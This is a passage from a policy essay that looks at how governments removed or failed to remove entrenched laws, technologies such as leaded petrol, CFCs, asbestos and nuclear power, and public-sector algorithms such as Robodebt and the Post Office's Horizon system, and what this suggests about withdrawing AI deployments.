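Another part of the selection problem is that policies may last only because people wanted them in the first place. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff addresses this with research on more than 800 policies that American states put to a referendum after 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed had almost the same support on the day, so any large difference between them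 later probably came from the result itself.

A century after the vote, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades. A close and partly accidental vote can therefore determine which policy people live under for several generations.

The method cannot establish whether a law becomes safer from repeal as it ages, because the fragile policies may again have disappeared first. But it shows that a law's survival does not prove lasting public support.

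Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies created their own supporters, although Pierson's theory would predict that they do. The explanation that best fitted his data was that a referendum comes when interest in a question is unusually high, and once that interest fades, nobody makes the effort to change the result. Policies that directly affected more people or had received more news coverage were less persistent.

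If AI deployments follow this pattern, the most durable may be obscure systems inside government that nobody is campaigning for or against. A chatbot that millions of people use would attract continuing attention, and the question of whether to keep it could come up repeatedly. Pierson's argument predicts almost the opposite, since he expected large groups of beneficiaries to make a policy harder to reverse. Officials would also have a reason to set a date for reviewing a system even if they expect no organised resistance, because they may otherwise forget about it.

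State referendums are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because most of the policies did not require people to retrain or companies to dismiss staff. Coate and Morris's mechanism, in which people defend a policy because they have spent money adapting to it, could be weak for those policies but strong for AI.

### From statutes to technologies

A law usually stays in force until somebody repeals it, but somebody has to keep paying for an AI system. An agency's contract runs out if nobody renews it, and a company can retire a product without asking a legislature. Repeal rates therefore probably understate how often AI deployments end. They are a better guide when the owner wants to keep the system running, because the government then has to act against resistance.

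A legislature may have to pass a new law to force a company to withdraw a product. This makes one of Ragusa's obstacles smaller, because lawmakers can bargain over the withdrawal date, exemptions and compensation. The other obstacles remain, because users and investors would face a definite loss and the party that had promoted the technology might defend its record.

The ten-year peak reflects the pace of American elections and the time new majorities need to form. It should not be treated as a deadline for AI, because people may adapt to an AI system much faster than that. Carpenter and Lewis's account of learning is easier to apply to AI. The risk of reversal should be low while nobody knows how a system performs, and should rise as evidence accumulates. How far it then falls would depend on how much users had spent on adapting and whether the public was still paying attention, and both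 can vary a great deal between systems of the same age.

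## Entrenched technologies that governments removed or failed to remove

Removing a technology is usually harder than repealing a law, because somebody has to rebuild a plant, redesign a product or find another source of income. Governments have tried to remove leaded petrol, ozone-depleting chemicals, asbestos, gambling machines and nuclear reactors, in each case years after people had built businesses or habits around the technology. Most of these efforts eventually succeeded, although one took about sixty years and another failed before it began. The size of the industry does not explain these differences very well.

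### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane. Higher octane keeps fuel from igniting too early and allows more powerful engines. Leaded fuel made up 90 percent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976 (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Oil companies, the makers of the additive and almost every driver depended on leaded fuel.

The first victims of leaded gasoline were easy to identify. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, describes a cluster of poisonings that killed five workers at a New Jersey refinery in the 1920s. Harm to the public was much harder to see, because a child who had lost a few IQ points looked like any other child. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall that the lead industry paid for most of the research. In the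 early 1970s, many public health scientists still thought old paint was the real problem.

Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal health rule on lead in petrol for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency took the view that the Clean Air Act of 1970 let it protect the public without irrefutable proof of harm. At the hearings, critics warned that the rule could endanger as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson, describing their own work, write that only one refinery closed, and that it was small and old. Newell and Rogers (2003) note in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that many very small refineries left the market later, partly because of the lead limits. But these refineries had also lost the favourable treatment they received under oil price controls.

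EPA issued the rule in December 1973, after an environmental group won a court order giving it 30 days to decide. Delays kept the limits from taking effect until 1979.

A separate rule did more to reduce dependence. From the 1975 model year, new cars came with catalytic converters. Lead destroys these, so the cars had to run on unleaded petrol. EPA made most petrol stations sell it and made carmakers fit filler inlets that accepted only unleaded nozzles. People with older cars could keep buying leaded petrol until they replaced their cars, so fewer people needed it each year and nobody had to give up a car.

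In 1981 the Reagan administration set out to relax the limits on lead in gasoline, as small refiners and additive makers wanted. Some large refiners had already paid for equipment that raised octane without lead. Loeb explains in *Leading the Charge* that these firms now had more to gain from making their competitors bear the same cost than from deregulation. The public also opposed relaxing the limits, and new evidence on lead's health effects came out in 1982. EPA tightened the limits instead. Here the switching costs in Coate and Morris's model favoured removing lead.

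EPA made the new limits easier for small refiners by letting companies trade lead rights. A refinery could exceed the limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol by buying rights from a refinery that stayed below it. For example, if two refineries each made a million gallons, one with 0.6 grams per gallon and the other with 1.6, the second could comply by buying rights to 500,000 grams from the first. Rights typically cost less than a cent per gram at that stage, so the second refinery would pay less than $5,000. During 1985 refiners could save unused rights, and they put aside 10.6 billion grams before the limit fell to 0.1 grams per gallon in 1986.

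Newell and Rogers conclude that letting refiners trade and save rights cut the cost of the phase-down by hundreds of millions of dollars. The scheme hardly compensated small refiners, because the money went mostly from them to large ones, but a uniform limit would have cost them more. The scheme was also hard to police. About 600 businesses that blended alcohol into fuel joined the market and sent the EPA reports full of errors.

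The limits on refineries accounted for about 36 percent of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988. Much of the rest came from drivers replacing their old cars. Congress's final ban took effect in 1996, when almost no lead was left to remove. Between the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with elevated blood lead fell by 98 percent.

Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data, but 117 countries still used it in 2002. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) describes how the agency and its partners then spent 19 years helping governments end its use, partly by investing in refinery upgrades. Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted. Innospec, which made the lead additive, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it, according to the British Serious Fraud Office's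 *Innospec Ltd*. Indonesia had planned to go lead-free in 2000, but a company note quoted by Peeples (2014) put Innospec's later sales there at 28,390 tons, worth $277 million.

The use of leaded petrol in road vehicles ended worldwide in July 2021, when Algeria used up its last stocks. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Nobody could see or feel this happening, and the likely result, more skin cancer, would appear decades later. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and the term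 "ozone hole" helped the public picture the damage.

Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. They tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, when they set the end of 1995 as the deadline for rich countries to stop production. Poorer countries had until 2010. Rich countries therefore took about 11 years to stop production after the discovery of the ozone hole, or 21 years after the first warning.

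The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had disputed the science for years before it came out in favour of international limits in 1986. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. DuPont could make substitutes, but they were more expensive, and few customers would pay extra for them while CFCs remained on sale. A treaty that removed CFCs from every major market at once would create demand for the substitutes. Smaller producers that had done less research stood to gain less from such a treaty.

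Poorer countries had contributed little to the damage to the ozone layer and did not want to pay to fix it. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and it has since received more than $4 billion. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them another reason to join.

Some users had no good alternative at first, notably people with asthma whose inhalers used CFCs to propel the drug. Governments could apply for an exemption if a use was essential to health, safety or the functioning of society and no acceptable substitute existed. American pharmacies kept selling the most common type of CFC inhaler until the end of 2008, after which patients had to switch to more expensive patented replacements. A similar exemption would suit an AI system that causes harm in general use but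 that a small group, such as people with a particular disability, cannot yet do without.

Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one CFC banned under the Montreal Protocol rose after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after they published their findings. Many CFC substitutes also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the protocol in 2016 to reduce those too.

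### Asbestos in the United States

The evidence of harm was much stronger for asbestos, a fireproof mineral fibre, and removing it took much longer. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild 2023) dates the first evidence of cancer among American asbestos workers to the 1930s and a broad scientific consensus to the 1960s. By low estimates, asbestos killed about 300,000 Americans in the twentieth century. Many were workers who fell ill decades after breathing in the dust.

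Builders, carmakers and chemical companies used asbestos, and the law favoured products already on sale. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA reviewed new chemicals before they reached the market. Existing chemicals could stay unless the agency showed they posed an "unreasonable risk". A government that required safety reviews only for new AI systems would give systems already in use the same protection.

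In 1989, ten years after it started work on asbestos, EPA banned most asbestos products in three stages. Manufacturers sued. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that asbestos was toxic but overturned the ban. The law required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level. EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation, and had not estimated how many lives intermediate steps, such as stricter workplace rules, could save.

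The judges also objected to EPA's figures. The agency estimated that banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. It counted only the lives saved over thirteen years, although a young worker exposed to asbestos would remain at risk much longer. The court wanted stronger reasons for banning products that had no substitute, and faulted the agency for ignoring evidence that some substitutes might also cause cancer.

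Many people concluded from the ruling that the law made a ban impossible. Rothschild disputes this, citing documents from EPA's archives that show the agency could have justified the ban with information it already had by quantifying more of the benefits. The agency had also lost time arguing with the White House budget office over whether the workplace safety regulator should deal with asbestos instead. If Rothschild is right, the industry won partly because EPA had prepared its case badly. The defeat discouraged the agency so much that it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power until Congress changed the law in 2016.

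Asbestos use fell anyway. Workers had been winning damages from manufacturers since the 1970s, and the cost of these claims probably did more than EPA to drive asbestos out of most products. By 2024 the largest remaining users were eight plants that made chlorine, some of it for disinfecting drinking water. ASDWA's *EPA Finalizes Asbestos Ban* (2024) reports that state drinking-water officials had told EPA they were concerned about the supply. Anyone who drank treated water in the areas these plants supplied now depended on asbestos, knowingly or not.

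EPA stopped asbestos imports for these plants at once and gave the plants time to convert. Two-thirds of American chlorine already came from plants that did not use asbestos, according to EPA's *Biden-Harris Administration finalizes ban on ongoing uses of asbestos* (2024). The rule covers chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in commercial use. It gives most of the eight plants five years to convert, but a company converting three plants to a more complicated technology has up to twelve years for the last one. A government site that handles nuclear waste can use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

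The asbestos ban is still in force. EPA considered rewriting it in 2025 but dropped the idea in July. Chemical companies then argued in court that the ban went too far, while a trade union and health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act to survive an appeal.

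The asbestos ban survived on procedure, however, and its legal basis remains untested. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two months earlier, other judges on the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. Compliance may protect the asbestos ban better than the ruling does. *Chemical Industry Coalition Drops One Claim in Asbestos Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the industry withdrew part of its case because companies were already meeting one of the requirements, so winning would no longer have helped them.

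### Gambling machines in Norway and Australia

Profits from gambling machines supported community organisations in both Norway and Australia. Norway removed the machines. Australia proposed a weaker measure, requiring players to set a limit on their losses, but abandoned it.

In Norway, charities held the licences for slot machines in shops and kiosks, and private companies ran most of the machines for a share of the takings. The Red Cross and other organisations came to rely on the income. Spending on the machines and concern about addiction both rose steeply in the early 2000s. In 2003 parliament voted to give Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, a monopoly on the machines. Private operators challenged the law up to the EFTA Court, which hears disputes about European market rules in Norway, and lost in 2007. By then the government had stopped the machines from accepting banknotes,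 and in July 2007 it removed them.

The state offset part of the charities' losses by paying them compensation during the changeover and giving them a share of Norsk Tipping's profits afterwards. The company later replaced the withdrawn machines with more restricted ones of its own, which required a personal card and capped players' losses. A centre-right government had proposed the monopoly and a centre-left government carried it out, so neither side could easily blame the other.

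Ingeborg Lund's *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers When EGMs Are Banned* (2009) followed adults who had played the old machines. After the ban they gambled less, had fewer problems, and showed little sign of moving to other games or to illegal machines. The study had no comparison group, and some heavy gamblers would probably have cut down anyway. But research on Norwegian teenagers found that they played the machines about a fifth less often after the machines stopped accepting banknotes in 2006, which suggests that the restrictions themselves made a difference.

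The improvement may not have lasted. Surveys by the University of Bergen put problem gambling at 0.9 percent of the population in 2015 and 1.4 percent in 2019. Over the same period, online casino games became more popular, and people could still gamble on their phones after the machines were removed.

Australia's attempt to limit losses on gambling machines began after the 2010 election, when Julia Gillard's Labor Party needed the support of independent members of parliament to form a government. One of them, Andrew Wilkie, agreed to support Labor if it required players of high-loss machines to set a maximum loss before they started. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had recommended a similar scheme that year. It estimated that people with gambling problems accounted for about 40 percent of spending on the machines.

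Many of the machines belonged to social clubs, which used the profits to pay for cheap meals, sports grounds and local teams. The clubs and the hotel industry ran advertisements calling the plan un-Australian, and concentrated on districts that Labor held by small majorities. In November 2011, an opposition member became Speaker, which gave the government a spare vote, so it no longer needed Wilkie's. Gillard abandoned the promise in January 2012. Parliament passed a weaker law later that year, and the next government repealed most of it in 2014.

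The clubs' campaign had made the plan politically harder to keep, but Gillard dropped it only after the balance of votes in parliament changed. Pierson's argument fits this case well. The clubs faced a definite loss, had members in every district and could threaten particular politicians, while the people who would have benefited were mostly ashamed of their gambling and had no comparable organisation.

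Norway's charities had as much reason to fight as Australia's clubs, but the government offered them another source of income. Australia offered the clubs time to adapt but didn't guarantee their revenue. Norway's national government also controlled gambling, whereas Australian states regulated the machines and collected tax from them. Another difference was that clubs in New South Wales had operated machines since the 1950s. The two cases are consistent with the polling evidence that governments can offset losses with gains, but they cannot show that a guaranteed income would have won over the clubs.

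### German nuclear power

A government can overcome an industry that depends on a technology and still be wrong to remove it. Germans disagree about whether their government was wrong to close the country's nuclear reactors. The reactors supplied nearly a third of Germany's electricity in 2000, when a government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated their closure with the power companies. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. Companies could transfer these allowances between reactors, much as American refiners traded lead rights. The companies got predictable closing dates, and the government avoided paying compensation.

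A new coalition under Angela Merkel overturned the agreement in late 2010, extending the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Merkel suspended the extension within days and ordered the oldest reactors shut down. By the summer, parliament had voted by a large majority to close eight of the seventeen reactors permanently and the rest by the end of 2022. The Social Democrats and Greens had wanted an exit all along, so no large party stood to gain from attacking her reversal. The next government, led by the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, kept the last three reactors running for a few extra months during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They closed on April 15, 2023.

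Germany's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes made its nuclear exit more expensive. The constitutional court ruled in 2016 that the state could close the reactors but owed the companies some compensation for generating allowances they could no longer use and for investments they had made while relying on the extension. The government settled with them in 2021 for about €2.4 billion. A minister who extends an AI contract after officials have planned its end could leave her successor owing similar compensation.

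Critics of closing Germany's reactors point to what replaced them. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data to estimate how power plants would have run if the reactors that closed after Fukushima had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports made up most of the lost electricity, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

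Supporters reply that Germany also avoided more radioactive waste and a small chance of an enormous disaster. In 2011 the actuarial firm Versicherungsforen Leipzig, working for the renewable energy industry, estimated that a severe accident could cause about €6 trillion of damage. Supporters also credit the exit with encouraging investment in wind and solar power, which by 2023 produced far more electricity than the reactors ever had. Critics answer that if the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal instead.

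Much of the dispute is about how likely an accident is and how much it would cost. If the closures cost €5 billion a year and a severe accident would cost €500 billion, the closures are worthwhile only if they reduce the annual chance of an accident by at least 1 percentage point. If an accident would cost €6 trillion, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,200. Jarvis and colleagues thought that policymakers would have to overestimate the danger considerably to conclude that the benefits exceeded the costs.

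The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that reactions to Fukushima and earlier accidents contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear energy, and that governments could make the same mistake by restricting AI too bluntly. Germany's experience supports the narrower point that a dramatic accident can lead a government to end a deployment even when the alternative routinely does more harm. For example, a government might withdraw an AI diagnostic system after one notorious death, even if the doctors who replaced it made more mistakes.

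### What separated success from failure

The dates in this table are approximate, because experts rarely agree on when evidence of harm became good enough to justify action.

| Case | Who depended on it | Visibility of harm | Substitute | Compensation or relief | Who took the blame | Time from good evidence to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, US | Refiners, additive makers, drivers | Low for the public | Unleaded fuel | Tradable rights, extra time | EPA, then shared with refiners | 23 years (1973–1996) |
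| CFCs | Chemical and refrigeration firms, patients | Low until 1985 | Available, but dearer | Fund for poorer countries, exemptions | Shared among governments | 11 years in rich countries, 25 in poorer ones |
| Asbestos, US | Builders, carmakers, chlorine plants | High, but delayed | For most uses | Long phase-outs | EPA and manufacturers | About 60 years to the 2024 ban; some use continues |
| Gambling machines, Norway | Charities, operators, shops | High | Restricted state machines | Replacement income for charities | Shared between parties | About 5 years |
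| Gambling machines, Australia | Clubs, hotels, state treasuries | High | The same machines with loss limits | No guaranteed income | Labor politicians | No limits, despite a critical national inquiry in 1999 |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Power companies, workers, customers | High abroad, low at home | Coal, imports, renewables | €2.4 billion for companies | Shared between parties | Harm disputed; 23 years from the first agreement |

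Neither the visibility of the harm nor the number of users decided these cases. Asbestos killed identifiable workers for decades before governments banned it, while governments acted on CFCs before anyone could identify a victim. Leaded petrol was removed even though almost every American driver had once used it, while gambling machines stayed in Australia even though far fewer people gambled heavily on them.

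Substitutes mattered more, especially when a powerful organisation stood to gain from them. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, large refiners had already invested in unleaded petrol, and Norsk Tipping took over the slot machine market. In Australia, no large business expected to profit from loss limits. A government that wants to withdraw an AI system should therefore look for a rival vendor or a group of employees that would gain from the change. It should also check the substitute for harms of its own, as the experience with CFCs and German coal suggests.

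Governments that succeeded in removing a technology also gave the groups that could block removal something they needed. Small refiners got tradable lead rights, poorer countries got money, and Norwegian charities got a new source of income. The help went to those with the power to resist, who were not always the ones who lost most. Asthma patients had to pay more for their inhalers, and small refiners had to buy lead rights from large ones.

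Legal standards explain much of the difference between lead and asbestos. EPA could limit lead without conclusive proof of harm, but to ban asbestos it had to show that no milder rule would be adequate. This partly supports the view that terms set in advance decide the outcome. But legislators wrote both laws decades after the products had gone on sale, so a government that failed to set terms at the start may be able to set useful ones later. Governments also removed leaded petrol and CFCs, although nobody had planned an exit when they first went on sale. That is good evidence that governments can correct a mistake late, though millions of people were exposed to lead in the meantime.

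Six cases are too few to separate these influences. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations do not appear in the table. Several factors also occurred together. Norway, for example, had compensation, a state company ready to take over and support from both sides of politics, and nobody can tell from one country which was essential.

These cases also don't show how often governments succeed. Historians and policy writers tend to write about famous successes, and about failures that came close enough to success to cause a fight. Suppose governments removed 20 out of 100 harmful technologies, and writers described ten of the removals but only five of the 80 failures. A reader would count ten successes in fifteen cases, or 67 percent, when the true rate was 20 percent. Estimating the true rate would require a list of harmful technologies chosen without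 regard to what happened to them, which would be hard to make because people may never recognise the harm done by a technology that nobody tried to remove.

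## Algorithms that public bodies stopped or kept

Researchers have begun to collect cases of algorithms that organisations stopped using, and these cases are more like current AI than petrol or asbestos are. They are good evidence of how reversals happen but weak evidence of how often, because nobody has a full list of the harmful systems that agencies kept.

### How campaigns against algorithms unfold

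*The Fall of an Algorithm* traces 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24, at least one organisation abandoned the algorithm. The researchers built timelines from news reports, court papers and public records, and found six phases that tend to recur, though often out of order.

A campaign against a system begins when outsiders discover that it exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh used crime-prediction software for about 20 months before a research paper made it public. Critics then diagnose the problem by testing the system's output or obtaining records about its design. When Missouri published a plan to use an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, legal aid groups estimated the effect by working with nurses who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients.

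Dissemination means spreading the criticism through protests, social media or the press. Two weeks after an Associated Press story, Oregon decided to stop a four-year pilot that scored reports of child abuse and neglect. Dialogue follows when the system's owner answers the critics, often by denying the problem at first. Owners who dealt with complaints in private were much less likely to change anything than owners who had to answer in public.

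The owner then decides whether to leave the system alone, repair it or give it up. After complaints, Jordan stopped using an algorithm to set the size of poor families' cash payments but kept using it to decide which families qualified. Most owners who gave up a system did so by choice. When a court or regulator forced them to, the process usually took years. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people spent 2,000 hours on a case and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement.

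The researchers call the last phase death. It covers what happens to past decisions, the work the system did and the product itself. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's technology in 2023 and kept versions of the software in use.

The researchers also compared systems that were stopped within days with systems that lasted for years, and identified seven factors in how long a system lasted. Five concern what critics can find out and do. Systems were stopped sooner when owners announced them in advance, when outsiders could test them, when the press reported criticism, when owners had stated an aim that critics could attack, and when lawmakers were willing to pass a simple ban instead of leaving lawyers to argue from older laws.

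Algorithms in consumer products were dropped sooner than algorithms that agencies used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone systems were also easier to drop than systems that other work relied on. When a court ruled against Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, for example, officials scrambled to devise a new process and train people to do the assessments.

Back-office systems lasted longer than consumer products in these cases, partly because the people they affected did not know about them. Once critics had found such a system, the main obstacle to removing it was often the work that relied on it. The finding about consumer products seems to contradict Pierson's reasoning, which suggests that back-office systems should be easier to remove because few people would miss them. But a company that withdraws its own embarrassing chatbot doesn't face the opposition that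 a government must overcome to ban a popular one.

The 40 cases cannot show how much each factor matters. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation and stopped adding more when new ones suggested no new themes. This is a sensible way to find factors that might matter, but it leaves out systems that nobody noticed or that an agency dropped without a campaign.

### Why the counts are not a success rate

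Chappidi and Singh started from a much larger collection, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. It had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and in 143 of them the owner's recorded response included a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal". They removed 52 of these, mostly because no AI system was involved or the owner had only changed the system or brought it back. That left 91 abandonments, 77 of them after deployment.

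Each case could have several causes. The numbers in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its summary table, but the four most common causes are the same in both.

| Cause of abandonment | Cases, in the text | Cases, in the summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 |
| Feedback from users, experts, campaigners or the press | 48 | 45 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 | 37 |
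| Technical problems | 26 | 23 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 4 |
| Problems within the organisation | 3 | 10 |

Ethical concerns dominate partly because people report to such a database when they think something is wrong. To find less visible cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems. Respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought their organisations should have abandoned. Technical problems played a part in 14 of these 17 cases and ethical concerns in only three. One respondent had warned that a tool for reading leases would make things up, but the client wanted AI anyway.

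Only one of the 12 abandoned systems, a chatbot that helped people apply for public assistance, had been deployed. Its problems included changed priorities and low use during a pilot. The survey is therefore better evidence of why organisations stop building AI than of whether they can remove it once people depend on it.

Several systems that seemed to have ended came back or continued in part. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later ran them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed its facial analysis but kept the rest. Chappidi and Singh left such cases out of the 91, but someone checking a few months after the announcement could easily have counted them as reversals.

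Organisations abandoned 60 percent of the systems in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, but only about 4 percent of the entries in the incident database record an abandonment. Neither figure measures how often governments succeed in removing harmful systems. Both collections include private products, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes. Many database entries describe a single error that nobody thought was a reason to end the system, and others describe unresolved disputes. Neither collection includes harmful systems that agencies run without public notice.

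*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Only 31 of these were already in use. Critical media coverage contributed to 17 of the 31 cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to 18. Across all 61, the most common reason was officials' own doubts about whether the system worked, a factor in about half the cases. This supports the view that governments can learn from use, although an agency loses very little by dropping a tool it finds useless.

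The study also gives dates for nine systems, or groups of similar systems, that public bodies used and then dropped. They lasted two to eleven years, with a median of four. The typical harmful system probably lasts longer, since the sample includes only those that ended. As with older technologies, calculating a success rate for reversals would require a list of systems chosen without regard to how they ended, but most of these countries had no register of public algorithms.

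### Exam grades, Robodebt, SyRI and Horizon

The time to reversal varied widely across four well-documented systems. None used anything like a current AI model, and two relied on very simple calculations.

| System | People harmed | Who relied on it | Fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grading, England | Students with lowered grades | Exam regulator, universities | Teachers' grades, already collected | Dropped four days after results |
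| Robodebt, Australia | People billed for false debts | Welfare agency, national budget | Checking debts with payslips | Ended after about three years |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Residents under suspicion, mostly in poorer areas | A few agencies and cities | Ordinary fraud investigations | Ended after about six years |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | Post office branch operators | The Post Office, its branches and customers | None ready | Kept for years after a court exposed its faults |

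England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. To prevent inflated grades, the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. A strong student could therefore miss out on a top grade because their school had rarely produced them. When A-level results came out on August 13, about 39 percent of grades were lower than those the teachers had submitted. Students protested, and on August 17 the government let them have the teachers' grades instead.

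This system was unusually easy to reverse. The harm reached hundreds of thousands of families on the same morning, and students could compare their results with what their teachers had expected. Universities were filling places that week, so ministers could not put off a decision. The replacement grades were already on file. Students whom the algorithm had favoured kept the higher grade, so they lost nothing and had little reason to organise against the change.

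Withdrawing the algorithm still caused problems. The share of A-levels awarded one of the top two grades rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent in 2020, and popular universities had to find room for more students than they had planned. The case is also a weak test of dependence, because Ofqual had used the algorithm for only one set of results and nobody had had time to build anything around it.

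Robodebt lasted much longer, although its error was easier to explain. From 2016, Australia's welfare agency compared benefit records with yearly income from tax records. If someone did not supply payslips, the system often assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have been working while she claimed, and the agency could demand money she did not owe.

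Automation let the agency increase these checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people disputing their debts, and a Senate inquiry began soon after. The agency nevertheless kept averaging incomes until November 2019. Lawyers in another government department had advised in 2014 that the method would not be lawful without new legislation.

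The government could keep using averaged income to claim debts partly because it avoided a binding ruling. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, decided that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The agency accepted the decision in that case and did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case, for Deanna Amato, in which the government conceded that the debt was unlawful.

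The government itself depended on Robodebt, because it had put the expected savings into its budgets. No group of users campaigned for the scheme. Its victims were numerous but scattered, and many assumed that the agency must be right. Robodebt ended because of a court case, after two years of publicity had failed to stop it. The coalition that introduced the scheme had won the 2019 election and was still in office when the scheme ended. This does not fit the pattern that Ragusa and Birkhead found in Congress, where repeal usually comes only after the other party wins.

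A court also ended the Dutch System Risk Indication (SyRI), but on privacy grounds. SyRI combined government records on matters such as taxes, benefits, housing and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it in a handful of projects, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a large trade union sued the state. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government did not appeal.

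The groups argued that SyRI was intrusive and too secret for anyone to check. Because they could rely on a right that existed before deployment, they did not have to find people whom SyRI had wrongly accused. That would have been difficult, since residents often did not know that officials had analysed their data. SyRI was also easy to give up because agencies had used it so little. However, the Dutch senate continued SyRI's purpose in 2024 by approving a broader law on sharing data to fight crime and fraud, which critics call "Super SyRI".

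By contrast, the Post Office, a state-owned company, kept using its Horizon accounting system. Fujitsu built Horizon, and the Post Office introduced it in branches from 1999. Faults in the system made it look as if money was missing. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and others lost their savings or their businesses. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in earlier versions could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in 2024.

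By then the public sympathised with the victims, the government had accepted that they were innocent, and no political party defended Horizon. The Post Office still could not switch it off, because thousands of branches, including those run by operators it had harmed, needed it for every sale, cash withdrawal and bill payment.

The Post Office struggled to replace Horizon. It gave up a plan to move the system to Amazon's computers, then began building its own replacement, whose estimated cost rose from £180 million to £1.1 billion. In 2025 it decided to look for a product to buy instead. Late that year it extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2027. It planned for another supplier to run Horizon from then until a new system was ready. Horizon was therefore due to remain in branches more than seven years after the High Court judgment.

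Horizon is good evidence that dependence can prevent a reversal even when there is political support for it. The Post Office stopped prosecuting branch operators, which ended the worst consequence without a new system, and later versions of Horizon may do less harm than the ones behind the convictions. But operators continued to report unexplained shortfalls, and the Post Office had no other system to put in the branches.

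Whether a fallback was available explains how long these systems lasted better than the number of people harmed does. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people and ran for years longer than the exam algorithm, while SyRI ended without any count of its victims. England already had replacement grades on file, whereas the Post Office had no other way to record a sale. Australia had another way to check debts, but using it meant giving up savings, and officials switched only when they were about to lose in court.

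### Whether bans on police technology last

Police forces that depend on an algorithm are well placed to defend it. They are organised, politicians listen to them, and they can point to particular crimes it helped to solve. *The Fall of an Algorithm* notes that American police unions and conservative groups have lobbied against bans on facial recognition.

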